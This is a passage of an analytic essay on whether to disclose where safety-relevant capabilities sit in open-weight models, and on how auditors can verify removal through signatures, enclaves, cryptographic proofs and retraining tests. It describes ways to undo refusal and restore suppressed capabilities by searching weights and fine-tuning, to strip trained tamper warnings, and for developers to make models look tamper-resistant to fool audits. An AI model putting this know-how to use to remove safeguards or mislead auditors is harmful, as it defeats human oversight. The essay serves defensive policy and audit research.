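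An enclave can also protect only the knowledge in the module. Any knowledge of the subject in GRAM's general weights would sit outside the enclave, on hardware the customer controls.

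## What changes when the place is published or made a common standard?

Armies hide their defences, while most computer security experts distrust any defence that has to stay hidden. Peter Swire, an American law professor who had worked on computer security at the White House, tried to work out when each side is right in his 2001 article *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security*. He started with a military base. Nobody expects the base to reveal where its booby traps are, but a software developer often has to reveal a great deal before other people will trust the code.

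Swire (2004), in *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, then reduced the problem to two questions. How much does a disclosure tell attackers that they would otherwise have missed? And how much does it help defenders, by showing them how to fix a weakness or by alerting more of them to it? The answers give four cases:

| | Little help to defenders | Much help to defenders |
|---|---|---|
| **Little help to attackers** | Public domain | Open source |
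| **Much help to attackers** | Military | Information sharing |

The booby traps fall under the military case. A widely used program falls under the open source case if attackers would find its flaws anyway and many outside programmers can help fix them. The model rates both effects as high or low, without numbers, so the security blog Shostack + Friends called it "semi-mathematical" in *Swire on Disclosure* (2004).

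Swire explains the disagreement by arguing that secrecy works best against a first attack. Soldiers storming a base may get only one attempt, and a hidden trap can stop them. A hacker can probe a firewall thousands of times and learn from every failure. On the Full Disclosure mailing list, Swire (2004) named three common features of computer security that make secrecy less useful: many attacks, learning from each one, and communication among attackers.

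Aitel (2004), of the security company Immunity, replied on the same list that Swire was using "attack" for two activities, breaking into somebody's computer and studying a program for weaknesses. People who study a program usually run it on their own machines, as often as they like, and can always return it to an earlier state. Swire thought this supported the theory, but pointed out that some software runs only on other people's systems.

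A hosted language model is software of that kind, but downloaded weights are not. Someone who has the weights can test one part of the model after another and start again from a clean copy after each mistake. Attackers also share what they find. By Swire's reasoning, keeping the location secret should do little to protect downloaded weights.

Even with unlimited attempts, the search takes effort. Programmers told Swire that finding new flaws takes hard work and expertise. Aitel suggested judging the difficulty by what people charge, and put most vulnerability researchers' pay between a petrol station attendant's and a first-year lawyer's. S, the effort of finding a capability's location, could be priced the same way.

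### Weaknesses that nobody can patch

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) asked whether lessons about disclosing software flaws carry over to AI research. They were responding to a dispute over GPT-2, a text generator. OpenAI held back the larger versions in February 2019 because it feared that people would use them to mass-produce fake reviews and news. Critics borrowed their objections from computer security, saying that attackers could build such a model anyway and that defenders needed to study it. Two master's students at Brown University published their own version to show how easy it was to build.

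Shevlane and Dafoe replied that disclosure works well for software because programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it to everyone. Mechanical locks are harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher showed that someone with an ordinary key to a building could work out the master key that opens every door. Locksmiths called the researcher irresponsible. The only complete remedy was to give up master keys, which meant changing locks by hand all over the world.

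They tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would do security more harm than good in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. Their main reason was that AI misuse tends to exploit social habits, which are hard to change. For example, criminals had already imitated a chief executive's voice by phone, and companies can't easily stop their staff from trusting a familiar voice. The argument was preliminary, concerned the field as a whole, and included no measurements.

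That reason doesn't apply directly to a capability's location, because the weakness is in a file. But released weights have the same problem as the locks, because the developer can't change the copies people already have. If disclosing a location reveals a weakness, attackers can exploit it in every copy already downloaded, while defenders can use the information only in later models.

The best argument for disclosing the location is that it allows outside scrutiny. Much of what this field knows about failed defences comes from people other than the developers, including those who retested TAR and the refusal decoys. Vendors who kept their white-box designs secret didn't get this kind of correction. Later models benefit from outside testing even if the current one can't.

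Shevlane and Dafoe also consider which attackers a publication helps. The most capable would have found the information anyway, and the least capable can't use it. Those in between, in what they call the "Goldilocks zone", gain the most. In terms of the earlier formula, if B is the most effort an attacker can spend, publishing a location turns failure into success only when

min(E, R) ≤ B < min(S + E, R).

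By the figures in the first section's table, publishing where the suppressed capability sits helps attackers who can put in at least 1 unit of effort but less than 5. For the module left in the file, publication helps many more people, because the range is from 1 to 41 units. It helps nobody restore the removed capability, which takes 500 units whether or not the attacker knows the place.

A researcher can also publish some parts of a finding and withhold others. Basic insights mostly help people with the skill to build on them, whereas finished code and easy-to-use tools help almost anyone. After studying the internal patterns behind refusal, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) published their measurements and diagnostic method in *Skin-Deep* but withheld attack-ready scripts and the altered weights from their tests. They acknowledge that withholding this material makes direct reuse harder but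 doesn't prevent reconstruction, because methods for removing refusal are already public. They also warn that attackers could use the paper's score to choose which models to target.

### Should interpretability findings be public?

Most knowledge about where capabilities sit in a model comes from interpretability research, which tries to explain what a model's parts do. In *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research* (2023), Hobbhahn and Chan asked whether interpretability findings might advance AI capabilities faster than safety. Someone who understands why a network works may also see how to build a better one.

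The essay was partly a response to H3, a new language model design that some safety researchers saw as a capability advance resulting from interpretability work. A participant in the original discussion recalled this in a comment on *Interpretability externalities case study* and added that H3 shouldn't change anybody's mind much in either direction, which is reasonable because one design is weak evidence about a whole field.

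The case for withholding findings is strongest for basic ones, because their uses are hard to foresee and nobody can withdraw them after publication. Supporters of more secrecy accept that it also slows safety research. As a compromise, some have proposed that researchers at different organisations share findings freely among themselves and promise not to use them to build stronger models.

A commenter on Hobbhahn and Chan's essay objected to treating interpretability as a special danger. The commenter argued that researchers should probably hold back a result they strongly suspect will advance capabilities, but that this applies in any field. They drew a comparison with nuclear research, where scientists had a specific reason to fear a bomb. Hobbhahn and Chan thought there was no general answer and would weigh how much each finding helps safety against how much it helps capabilities.

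Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to catch. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues) describes two papers that reached conflicting conclusions about the same behaviour in a model. A third study found that both were partly right but used methods too different to compare directly. A company that privately relied on either result might never have learned that it was incomplete.

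Shevlane and Dafoe suggest that researchers considering publication ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. They reject the common argument that another group will soon publish the same thing, since every group could use it.

This debate is mostly about building more capable models, so it covers only part of the question about tampering. A good search method is more useful than a map to someone who wants to tamper with a model, because it reduces S for every model on which it works, including models not yet trained, rather than for just one. Search methods are therefore more dangerous to publish than maps. But they are also what defenders need most, because a developer can't check whether a capability is gone without a way to look for it.

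### One layout for many models

A standard layout, like a search method, can help an attacker with more than one model. Suppose developers agreed to put the virology module in the same position in every model that has one. An attacker who found it in one model would then know where to look in all the others, even if the developers had told nobody outside the industry.

This can make a search worthwhile when it otherwise wouldn't be. With n models that all keep a capability in the same secret place, an attacker who wants to restore it in every one of them can search once and use the result n times, at a cost of S + nE. Retraining all of them costs nR. The search is cheaper when

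S + nE < nR, or n > S / (R − E).

With the first section's invented figures for a suppressed capability (S = 40, E = 1, R = 5), an attacker with one model wouldn't search. But searching reduces the total once more than ten models share the layout, since 40 / (5 − 1) = 10. With 20 models, the total falls from 100 units to 60. Twenty attackers with one model each would save the same amount if one of them found the place and told the rest.

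S would disappear if developers published the standard, or if each published a map of its own model. A shared layout would also save attackers part of E, the work of building a tool, because they could reuse the tool across models. Suppose building the tool takes 0.9 of the 1 unit and running it takes 0.1. Attacking twenty models with different layouts would take 20 units, because each would need a new tool. Attacking twenty with the same layout would take 0.9 + 20 × 0.1 = 2.9 units. The tool would also work on next year's models as soon as they were released.

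A common standard would also let defenders reuse their tools. One test could cover every model, and a failure in one would alert the developers of all the others. In software, this makes a shared standard worth the risk, because developers can patch the flaw. They can't patch open weights that people have already downloaded, so the warning would only help them improve the standard for future models.

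A standard for where developers *delete* a capability carries much less risk. If the capability is really gone, E is about equal to R, so the bottom of the fraction is close to zero and no realistic number of models makes searching worthwhile. The danger is that some developers might follow the same layout but keep the module for trusted customers. A thief who stole one of their complete models could then use other developers' documentation to find the module.

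### What random addresses achieved

Operating systems had a similar problem with computer memory. A running program keeps its instructions and data at numbered positions called addresses. When every copy of a program used the same addresses, an attacker who found a flaw could put the correct address into an attack and use that attack unchanged on every machine. This meant that worms, programs that spread themselves from one computer to the next, could multiply very quickly.

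Address-space randomization puts parts of the program at random addresses, usually each time it starts. The flaw is still there, but the attacker no longer knows which address to target, and a wrong guess normally crashes the program. In Swire's terms, this makes each attack more like a first attack, because what worked on one machine probably won't work on the next.

Shacham, Page and colleagues (2004), in *On the Effectiveness of Address-Space Randomization*, measured how much this helped. They added a typical flaw to a web server on an ordinary 32-bit Linux machine, where the relevant part of memory could be in only 65,536 positions (16 bits of randomness). Across ten trials, their attack took an average of 216 seconds, with a range of 29 to 810. They concluded that the only benefit on such machines was to slow the spread of worms slightly.

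Changing the addresses more often hardly helped, because even changing the layout after every guess only doubles an attacker's work, the same as adding one random bit. With n random bits, there are 2ⁿ possibilities. If the layout stays the same, the attacker can rule out each wrong guess and needs about half that many guesses on average. If it changes after every guess, the attacker can't rule anything out, and the average rises to 2ⁿ.

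Increasing the number of possible positions helped far more. Shacham and colleagues expected newer 64-bit machines to have at least 40 bits available, which gives about 17 million times as many positions as 16 bits. At the speed of their test, the average attack would take about 115 years. They ruled out guessing on that scale as a threat because somebody would almost certainly notice it.

An attacker searching a downloaded model doesn't run that risk. Kimi K3 has 83,328 experts, so the position of one is only 16 or 17 bits of information, about the same as the randomization that attackers broke in under four minutes. Testing an expert would take longer than sending a few bytes to a server. If each test took a minute, one machine could test them all in 58 days, and an attacker with more machines could divide the work.

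Every copy of a released model is identical, so the closest equivalent to randomization would be for developers to choose a different layout for each new model. That wouldn't protect a model whose layout had leaked, but attackers would have to start again with the next one.

### Refusal already varies

For refusal, ordinary training produces some of this variety unplanned. *Skin-Deep* looked for the layer where a model's internal activity differs most between harmful and harmless requests. Among eight models tested with their normal chat formatting, it was layer 12 of 32 in one and layer 46 of 48 in two others. Even two versions of Mistral's 7-billion-weight chat model differed, with the largest difference at layer 22 in one and layer 19 in the other. These positions are approximate, and *Skin-Deep* warns that a peak in an early layer may reflect the format of the input and have little to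 do with refusal.

The direction that matters also varies between models. At one layer in each of six models, the team removed a direction that earlier researchers had linked to refusal. Qwen-2.5-7B then refused 68 percent of harmful requests, compared with 86 percent after the removal of a random direction. Llama-3.1-8B refused 14 percent in both cases, so removing the direction had no more effect than removing a random one, but removing a different direction did reduce its refusals. In two of the six models, none of the directions tested had a detectable effect. Those two aren't necessarily safer, since changing a single layer is a mild test.

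Models with different designs can differ even more. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) found that one such model's refusal direction, applied unchanged to another, had an overlap of only 0.01 with the other model's own, where 1 would mean that the two were identical. Researchers can fit a translation between models, but similarity after translation is weak evidence that the original directions match. Even a random direction reached an overlap of up to 0.515 after translation, because the translation itself shifted directions towards the target model's refusal direction.

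Differences in layout between models have given refusal very little protection. *Skin-Deep* reports that different models arrange harmful and harmless requests in similar patterns, even though the strongest signal appears at different depths. An attacker can't reuse the location found in one model but can repeat the same kind of search on the next, and public tools already automate that search. Varying the layout protects a capability only if each new search takes substantial work. That may be true of knowledge such as virology, which is harder to locate. If so, a standard layout would help attackers more with that knowledge than with refusal.

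### Saying what was removed

A developer can tell the public which capability it reduced without saying where in the model that capability sits. Moonshot AI did this in October 2026 when it introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro. *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (AsiaOne, 2026) describes it as an open-weight model in the 3-trillion-weight class. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company had cut hacking data before releasing the weights.

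According to InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026), a Ukrainian account of a Reuters report, Moonshot removed cybersecurity material from both the training text and the practice tasks it used to train the model with rewards. It wanted to make the model worse at finding and exploiting software flaws while keeping its general programming ability. On the company's own test of those cybersecurity skills, K3.1 Pro scored 81 percent, compared with 90.5 percent for a version without these measures. This doubled its failure rate, but the model still did better than its predecessor.

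Moonshot filtered the training data, so it had no emptied place in the model to disclose. An attacker who reads the announcement learns which subject to teach the model, but could have learned as much by testing it for an afternoon. The announcement is more useful to defenders, who learn that a freely available model can still carry out most of the hacking tasks in the test. It therefore belongs closer to open source than to the military case in Swire's table. Moonshot also argues that open models help more organisations check their own software, but that argument supports releasing the weights and doesn't bear on whether to disclose what the model lacks.

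A developer that deletes a module could make the same kind of announcement, giving the subject and the test results but not the module's position. Outsiders could check part of it by running similar tests on the public model. But Moonshot's central comparison is with a version trained without the filtering, and nobody else can confirm how much difference the filtering made unless the company shares that version.

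## How can auditors inspect a safeguard without making it easier to undo?

A developer that deletes a module and publishes the rest of the model asks the public to take its word for the result, much as Moonshot does. An auditor, meaning an outsider who checks such claims, has to establish four things:

1. The developer changed or deleted the weights that it named.
2. The capability is absent from the rest of the model too.
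3. The capability stays absent after a stated amount of retraining.
4. The file that people use is the one the auditor tested.

An auditor who knows the position of the deleted neurons can confirm the deletion in a few minutes by opening the file and finding the zeros. This doesn't show that the capability is gone. When Jin and colleagues deleted hazardous experts from models, most of the hazardous knowledge remained elsewhere in the models, so an auditor who checked only those experts would have confirmed the deletion but missed the remaining knowledge.

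An auditor can do the other checks (questioning the model, retraining it and identifying its file) without knowing where any capability sits, so these checks conflict less with secrecy. The results can still mislead if the auditor tests the model at a different numerical precision from the released version, or uses only one question format.

### Access without a copy

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) argues for letting auditors see inside a model. At the time, outside audits of the leading closed models mostly relied on asking questions and checking the answers. Such audits can miss flaws because a model accepts far more possible inputs than anyone can try, and a developer who knows the test questions can train the model to pass them without fixing the underlying flaw. An auditor with the weights can fine-tune the model to look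 for dormant abilities, the same test that distinguishes a suppressed capability from a removed one.

White-box access can also give auditors evidence that a behaviour is absent, which they rarely get from questioning the model alone. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that might flatter its users' politics. If no classifier can predict from the model's internal activity whether a user is liberal or conservative, the model probably isn't adjusting its answers to the user's politics. They acknowledge that such methods are imperfect, and the poor record of tools for locating knowledge is a reason for caution with a subject as large as virology.

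*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum that every audit needs. Asking a system questions and examining its answers provides evidence about the actual system, regardless of its internal workings. The paper also points out that, leaving resources aside, stronger access brings an auditor closer to being able to rebuild the system. Its position is compatible with the other paper's argument that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit.

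Everyone already has white-box access to an open-weight model, but outsiders lack the training data, the documentation, the developer's test results and the version of the model from before the safeguard was added. Casper and colleagues call access to this kind of material "outside-the-box" and want auditors to have it in addition to white-box access.

With a closed model, the main objection is that auditors can leak. Casper and colleagues propose three kinds of protection:

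- A programming interface can let auditors run their own analyses on the developer's servers without copying the weights. Auditors might first develop their tests on a mock model.
- Auditors can work in a secure room at the developer's offices. The International Atomic Energy Agency has more than 300 inspectors who visit nuclear sites in person.
- Contracts and laws can punish disclosure, as they do in financial auditing.

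Casper and colleagues think that some outputs of an auditing interface could let an auditor reconstruct the model without receiving its file, but that sharing a small subset of the weights is unlikely to be dangerous. By that reasoning, a developer could show an auditor the few weights it had deleted and little else.

A location is harder to guard than a file, because an auditor can remember it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 auditors know the location and each independently has a 2 percent chance of revealing it. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33 percent. But that leak would only save an attacker the work of finding the location. A leaked copy of a closed model would be far worse, so it makes sense to focus protection on the weights.

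Casper and colleagues argue that developers have strong incentives to limit auditors' access unless the law requires it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) sets out graded "AI Assurance Levels" and calls for deep, secure and timely access. With these levels, a reader can see how thorough an audit was as well as whether the model passed.

### Hashes and signatures

The tool that needs the least computing is a hash, a short fingerprint that identifies a file and that anyone can calculate with a public formula. The common formula SHA-256 turns a file of any size into 256 bits, and changing one weight among billions gives a completely different result. If the auditor's report includes the hash, anyone who downloads the model can check that they have the version the auditor tested. Hashing a one-terabyte model takes about 17 minutes at a reading speed of one gigabyte per second.

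A digital signature adds proof of who published the file. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) introduced a free tool from the Open Source Security Foundation that signs models of any size and format. NVIDIA signs models before publishing them in its own catalogue. According to its description of the format, a list gives the hash of every file in the model, including the weights, the settings and the tokenizer (which splits text into tokens), and a single signature covers the whole list, so replacing any file invalidates the signature.

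Testing a model's behaviour is a poor substitute for this check. If a fraction ε of an auditor's possible questions would expose a change, then n random questions reveal it with probability

1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ.

When ε is 0.001, an auditor who asks a thousand questions has about a 63 percent chance of finding the change. But if the change affects only inputs with a trigger that the auditor never uses, ε is 0, and the auditor won't find it however many questions they ask.

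*Stronger Judges Do Not See More* (2026) tested in simulation whether evaluators who see only outputs can detect tampering. They accepted most of the tampered systems, and more sophisticated evaluators did worse. A rule-based evaluator accepted 88.6 percent on average, and GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, accepted 94.1 percent. Comparing hashes catches such changes without querying the system, provided the list of hashes covers the part that changed.

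Any change to a model's weights changes their hash, even when a developer legitimately compresses the model. In a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, Sharif proposes signing both the full-precision and the compressed weights, and extending the signatures to the copies that companies run. An auditor would still have to test each version, because compression can change what a model does.

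Signatures don't stop anyone from altering a private copy of a model. The altered file no longer matches the signature, but only the person who altered it is in a position to notice. Signing is useful to a hospital that wants to check it received the model it was promised, or to a hosting platform that wants to label modified copies.

### Tests in a sealed enclave

The auditor of a closed model may have no file to hash, and the developer may want to keep the model secret, just as the auditor wants to keep the test questions secret. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) address both problems by running the test in an enclave, the same kind of sealed hardware that can protect a module while it runs.

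The enclave first signs a statement of which software it is running, using a key that nobody can extract from the chip. The developer then sends in the encrypted model, and the auditor sends in the encrypted questions and test code. The enclave runs the test and releases one overall result, with a signature that ties it to the hashes of the model, the code and the questions. Anyone can look up the signed result in a public log. Customers who later use the model through another enclave can check that their answers come from the model that was tested.

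Schnabl and colleagues ran three standard benchmarks, with 500 prompts each, on a compressed version of Llama-3.1-8B. The enclave produced 1.84 tokens per second, compared with 202 on a graphics chip. It cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, about 48 times the graphics chip's $0.12. Most of the extra cost came from using an ordinary processor, while the enclave itself roughly doubled the price. They expect a version on suitable graphics chips to cut the overhead to as little as five times.

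The audit releases only the overall result, so an auditor's code could in principle inspect specific weights or retrain the model without anyone seeing the rest. Schnabl and colleagues tested only questions and answers, and retraining would need far more memory and computing power than their prototype had.

The method also requires trust in whoever makes the hardware. Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, objects that an enclave merely moves the trust to the chip vendor's keys and to the chip's built-in software and resistance to physical leaks. Repeating the audit on several vendors' hardware would make a false result harder to produce. But it would also put the model and the questions in several enclaves, and a flaw in any one could expose both.

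### Proofs about hidden weights

With cryptographic proofs, auditors don't have to trust a chip vendor. The developer first publishes a commitment, which fixes the weights the way a hash does. The developer then proves that those weights gave a particular output or score, and the auditor can check the proof without rerunning the model. If the proof is zero-knowledge, checking it reveals nothing about the weights beyond that result.

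Such checks are possible because verifying a calculation can be much easier than doing it. Language models mostly multiply large tables of numbers. A checker can verify a multiplication without repeating it by multiplying both sides of the claimed equation by the same random list of numbers and comparing the results. A wrong answer almost never passes. Proof systems use more elaborate versions of this idea, with commitments in place of the tables.

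The cost has fallen quickly. These systems ran on different hardware and prove somewhat different things, so the times give only a rough comparison.

| System | Largest model in the comparison | Time to produce a proof | Hides the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | 7 billion weights | 388 seconds for one run | Yes |
| zkLLMPoT (2026) | 13 billion | 131 seconds for 512 tokens, an estimate | Yes |
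| Sable (2026) | 32 billion | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | No |
| FlashProve (2026) | 401 billion | About 9 seconds per 1,024 tokens, in batches of 24 | Yes |

An auditor could use a Sable proof to confirm that a hosted service really runs the published model. A proof of 4,096 tokens costs about 6.4 cents and takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model. Checking a proof takes 19 seconds on one ordinary processor core. Solberg (2026) intends Sable for open models because roughly 20,000 proofs would gradually leak a closed model's weights. FlashProve, which Anthropic built, hides the weights, but by default each proof checks only one generated token. The figures for both systems come from *Sable*, and the zkLLM figure comes from *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026).

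Sable and FlashProve both prove the behaviour of a version of the model converted to whole-number arithmetic. In Sable's main test, this version chose the same next token as the original at 86.3 percent of positions. An auditor who relies on such a proof should therefore also test the converted version.

FlashProve-Next instead proves samples of the ordinary calculation. At its default settings, a provider could skip just under half of the work on every response and still pass. Song designed it to catch services that secretly substitute a cheaper model, which is a much larger change than altering a few weights.

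*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to what a safety auditor needs. The developer commits to the weights before the auditor chooses the test questions, so it can't train the model to pass them. The developer then proves what score those weights achieve. An auditor could choose text about viruses and require the model to predict it badly. The reported times are sums of measurements of separate operations on synthetic data, and the time for a 13-billion-weight model is partly interpolated. Liang and colleagues caution that a proof covers one stated property on the chosen data and doesn't guarantee safety more broadly.

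Other proofs concern the edit itself. *ZK-APEX* (2025) lets someone prove they applied an agreed unlearning procedure to private weights. The proof doesn't show that they erased the old copy or that the procedure removes the knowledge. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) describes proofs of unlearning as strong but resource-intensive, and better suited to simpler models.

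Proving a retraining test would be much harder, because the proof has to cover every training step. Liang and colleagues cite a system called Kaizen that takes 882 seconds per step on a network with about 10 million weights. At that rate, proving the 350 steps used to retrain the biology model in *Beyond Data Filtering* would take about three and a half days, but that model is 25 times larger than Kaizen's network, so the proof would probably take longer. For now, an auditor who wants to know whether a capability comes back has to retrain the model or trust someone who did.

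### Retraining under a fixed budget

A retraining test gives the most direct evidence about attackers who fine-tune. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, define exactly what such a test would have to guarantee. Let τ(θ; A) be the number of training updates that attack A needs to bring a capability back to a chosen level, starting from the released weights θ. A guarantee of B updates against a family of attacks means that

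B ≤ τ(θ; A) for every attack A in the family.

Auditors measure a safeguard by the fastest attack that undoes it, so trying more attacks can lower the estimate of its strength but never raise it. Passing a test shows only that the safeguard withstood the methods and budget the auditor tried. Safeguards built with tamper-resistant training have repeatedly passed their developers' tests and then failed under longer or slightly different attacks.

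Auditors can still make a passed test more informative by checking that the attack can restore a capability known to be merely suppressed. Without that check, a failed recovery shows little. Proud and Fram skipped a planned attack on one edited model because the same kind of attack had failed to undo even an ordinary unlearning method. They also checked whether models that resisted recovery could still learn anything new. The edited models learned five of eight invented facts, compared with six of eight for the original, so editing had not simply destroyed their ability to learn. A shared set of attacks, such as the one Hossain and colleagues published, makes results from different developers easier to compare.

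A more serious problem is that the speed of relearning can change while the model's answers stay the same. Rosati and colleagues retested two 6.9-billion-weight models from *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), which had presented data filtering as a way to build tamper-resistant models. One of the two was trained on filtered data.

After an attack of 293 updates on hazardous biology questions, the filtered model answered 58.5 percent of the training questions correctly and the unfiltered one 68.9 percent. Rosati and colleagues then changed the filtered model's weights in a way that took little compute and left its answers before the attack unchanged. After the same attack, the altered version reached 69.3 percent. A similar change to the unfiltered model increased the number of updates it needed to reach 60 percent accuracy from 125 to 225. The original filtered model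 needed 150.

A developer could therefore make an unfiltered model look more resistant than a filtered one without removing any knowledge, and an attacker might undo the effect just as easily. This evidence comes from three runs of one kind of attack on one pair of models. It also casts some doubt on the experiments that compared deletion with filtering, since part of any difference in relearning speed may come from how training happened to arrange the weights.

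Rosati and colleagues also proved, more generally, that the amount of information about a task remaining in a model can't by itself guarantee that the model will relearn the task slowly. They constructed an extreme case, a small mathematical model that retains no information about the task and still recovers it in one update. An auditor has to test both whether the information is absent and whether relearning is slow, because neither implies the other.

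### Asking the model

Some researchers are trying to make models report tampering. Proud and Fram studied rounding in a version of a 1.5-billion-weight model that its developers had trained to add a standard warning whenever changes to its weights suppressed its refusals. They give no figure for how reliably the warning appears.

Without special training, open models seem to have little ability to notice tampering. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) asked eight models from seven families whether someone had altered their internal calculations, and none did better than chance. *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (2026) changed models' answers while they were still writing them. All 19 models assigned lower probability to the text after the change, but almost none reported tampering. When they mentioned something odd, they attributed it to a typo or a joke. However, *Introspection Fine-Tuning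 (IFT)* (2026) reports that some ability to notice altered activity appears in models with 2 to 3 billion weights. The studies used different tests, which may explain the disagreement.

Training makes models much better at reporting changes to their internal activity. In the first of these studies, a trained model did this almost perfectly, even for changes it hadn't seen in training. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) cites a model with 32 billion weights that, after training, detected 95.5 percent of such changes with no false alarms. But researchers made these changes while the model was running, whereas an attacker who fine-tunes a model changes its weights permanently.

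An attacker could also remove the warning. *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?* (2026) found that two models were somewhat more likely to report tampering with their replies when it had actually happened, and that this difference disappeared when refusal was removed. If a trained warning depends on the same parts of the model as refusal, one attack could disable both. Even if the warning survived, the attacker would be the one to see it. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) recommends treating self-reports as an extra signal and not as an authority, which seems right for audits.

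Other tools examine a model from outside. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026) trains an add-on that gets a fine-tuned model to describe how its behaviour has changed. *Graph Metanetworks for Transformer Based Language Models* (2026) trains a separate network to detect fine-tuning from a model's weights and identify which weights changed. In small, controlled tests, it identified the changed weights with half the error of earlier networks of its type. An auditor who has the original file can find changed weights by comparing it with the modified one. These tools could help when the original is unavailable.

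### Four arrangements compared

The table compares four ways to handle a capability's location, assuming the attacker has the public file. "E" marks cells based on experiments, and "A" marks cells based on argument.

| Arrangement | What the auditor sees | What the attacker gains | What remains secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place secret | The model's behaviour and perhaps its weights, with no guide to them (A) | No map, but fine-tuning often restores suppressed abilities without one (E) | The place, until someone finds it; public tools already find refusal (E) |
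| Place known to auditors only | The named weights, before and after the change (A) | Nothing extra unless an auditor leaks, and then at most the cost of the search (A) | The place, if every auditor keeps quiet (A) |
| Place public, capability deleted | The gap in the weights, and what retraining brings back (E) | No overall head start over a filtered model when retraining all the weights (E); probably little from targeting the gap (A) | Nothing about the place (A) |
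| Place public, module under a key | The module's position; its contents only with the key or through an enclave (A) | Nothing useful from the position (A); nearly the full capability if the module leaks (E) | The key and the readable module (A) |

Disclosing a safeguard's details only to auditors is useful in fewer cases than one might expect. Secrecy adds little protection when fine-tuning easily restores the capability or when the developer has deleted it, and publishing where a deletion was made lets far more people check it. The case for confidential disclosure is strongest for refusal decoys, though they held up poorly against an attacker who knew they were in use.

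When a developer encrypts a hazardous module, the auditor has to check both the public part of the model and the encrypted block. The public part needs the same retraining tests as any other model with a deleted capability, and anyone can run them. For the encrypted block, the auditor has to confirm that it contains the module the developer describes and no other hazardous module. That requires running tests where the module is readable, either in an enclave or on the developer's premises, so the auditor never needs to take the key away.
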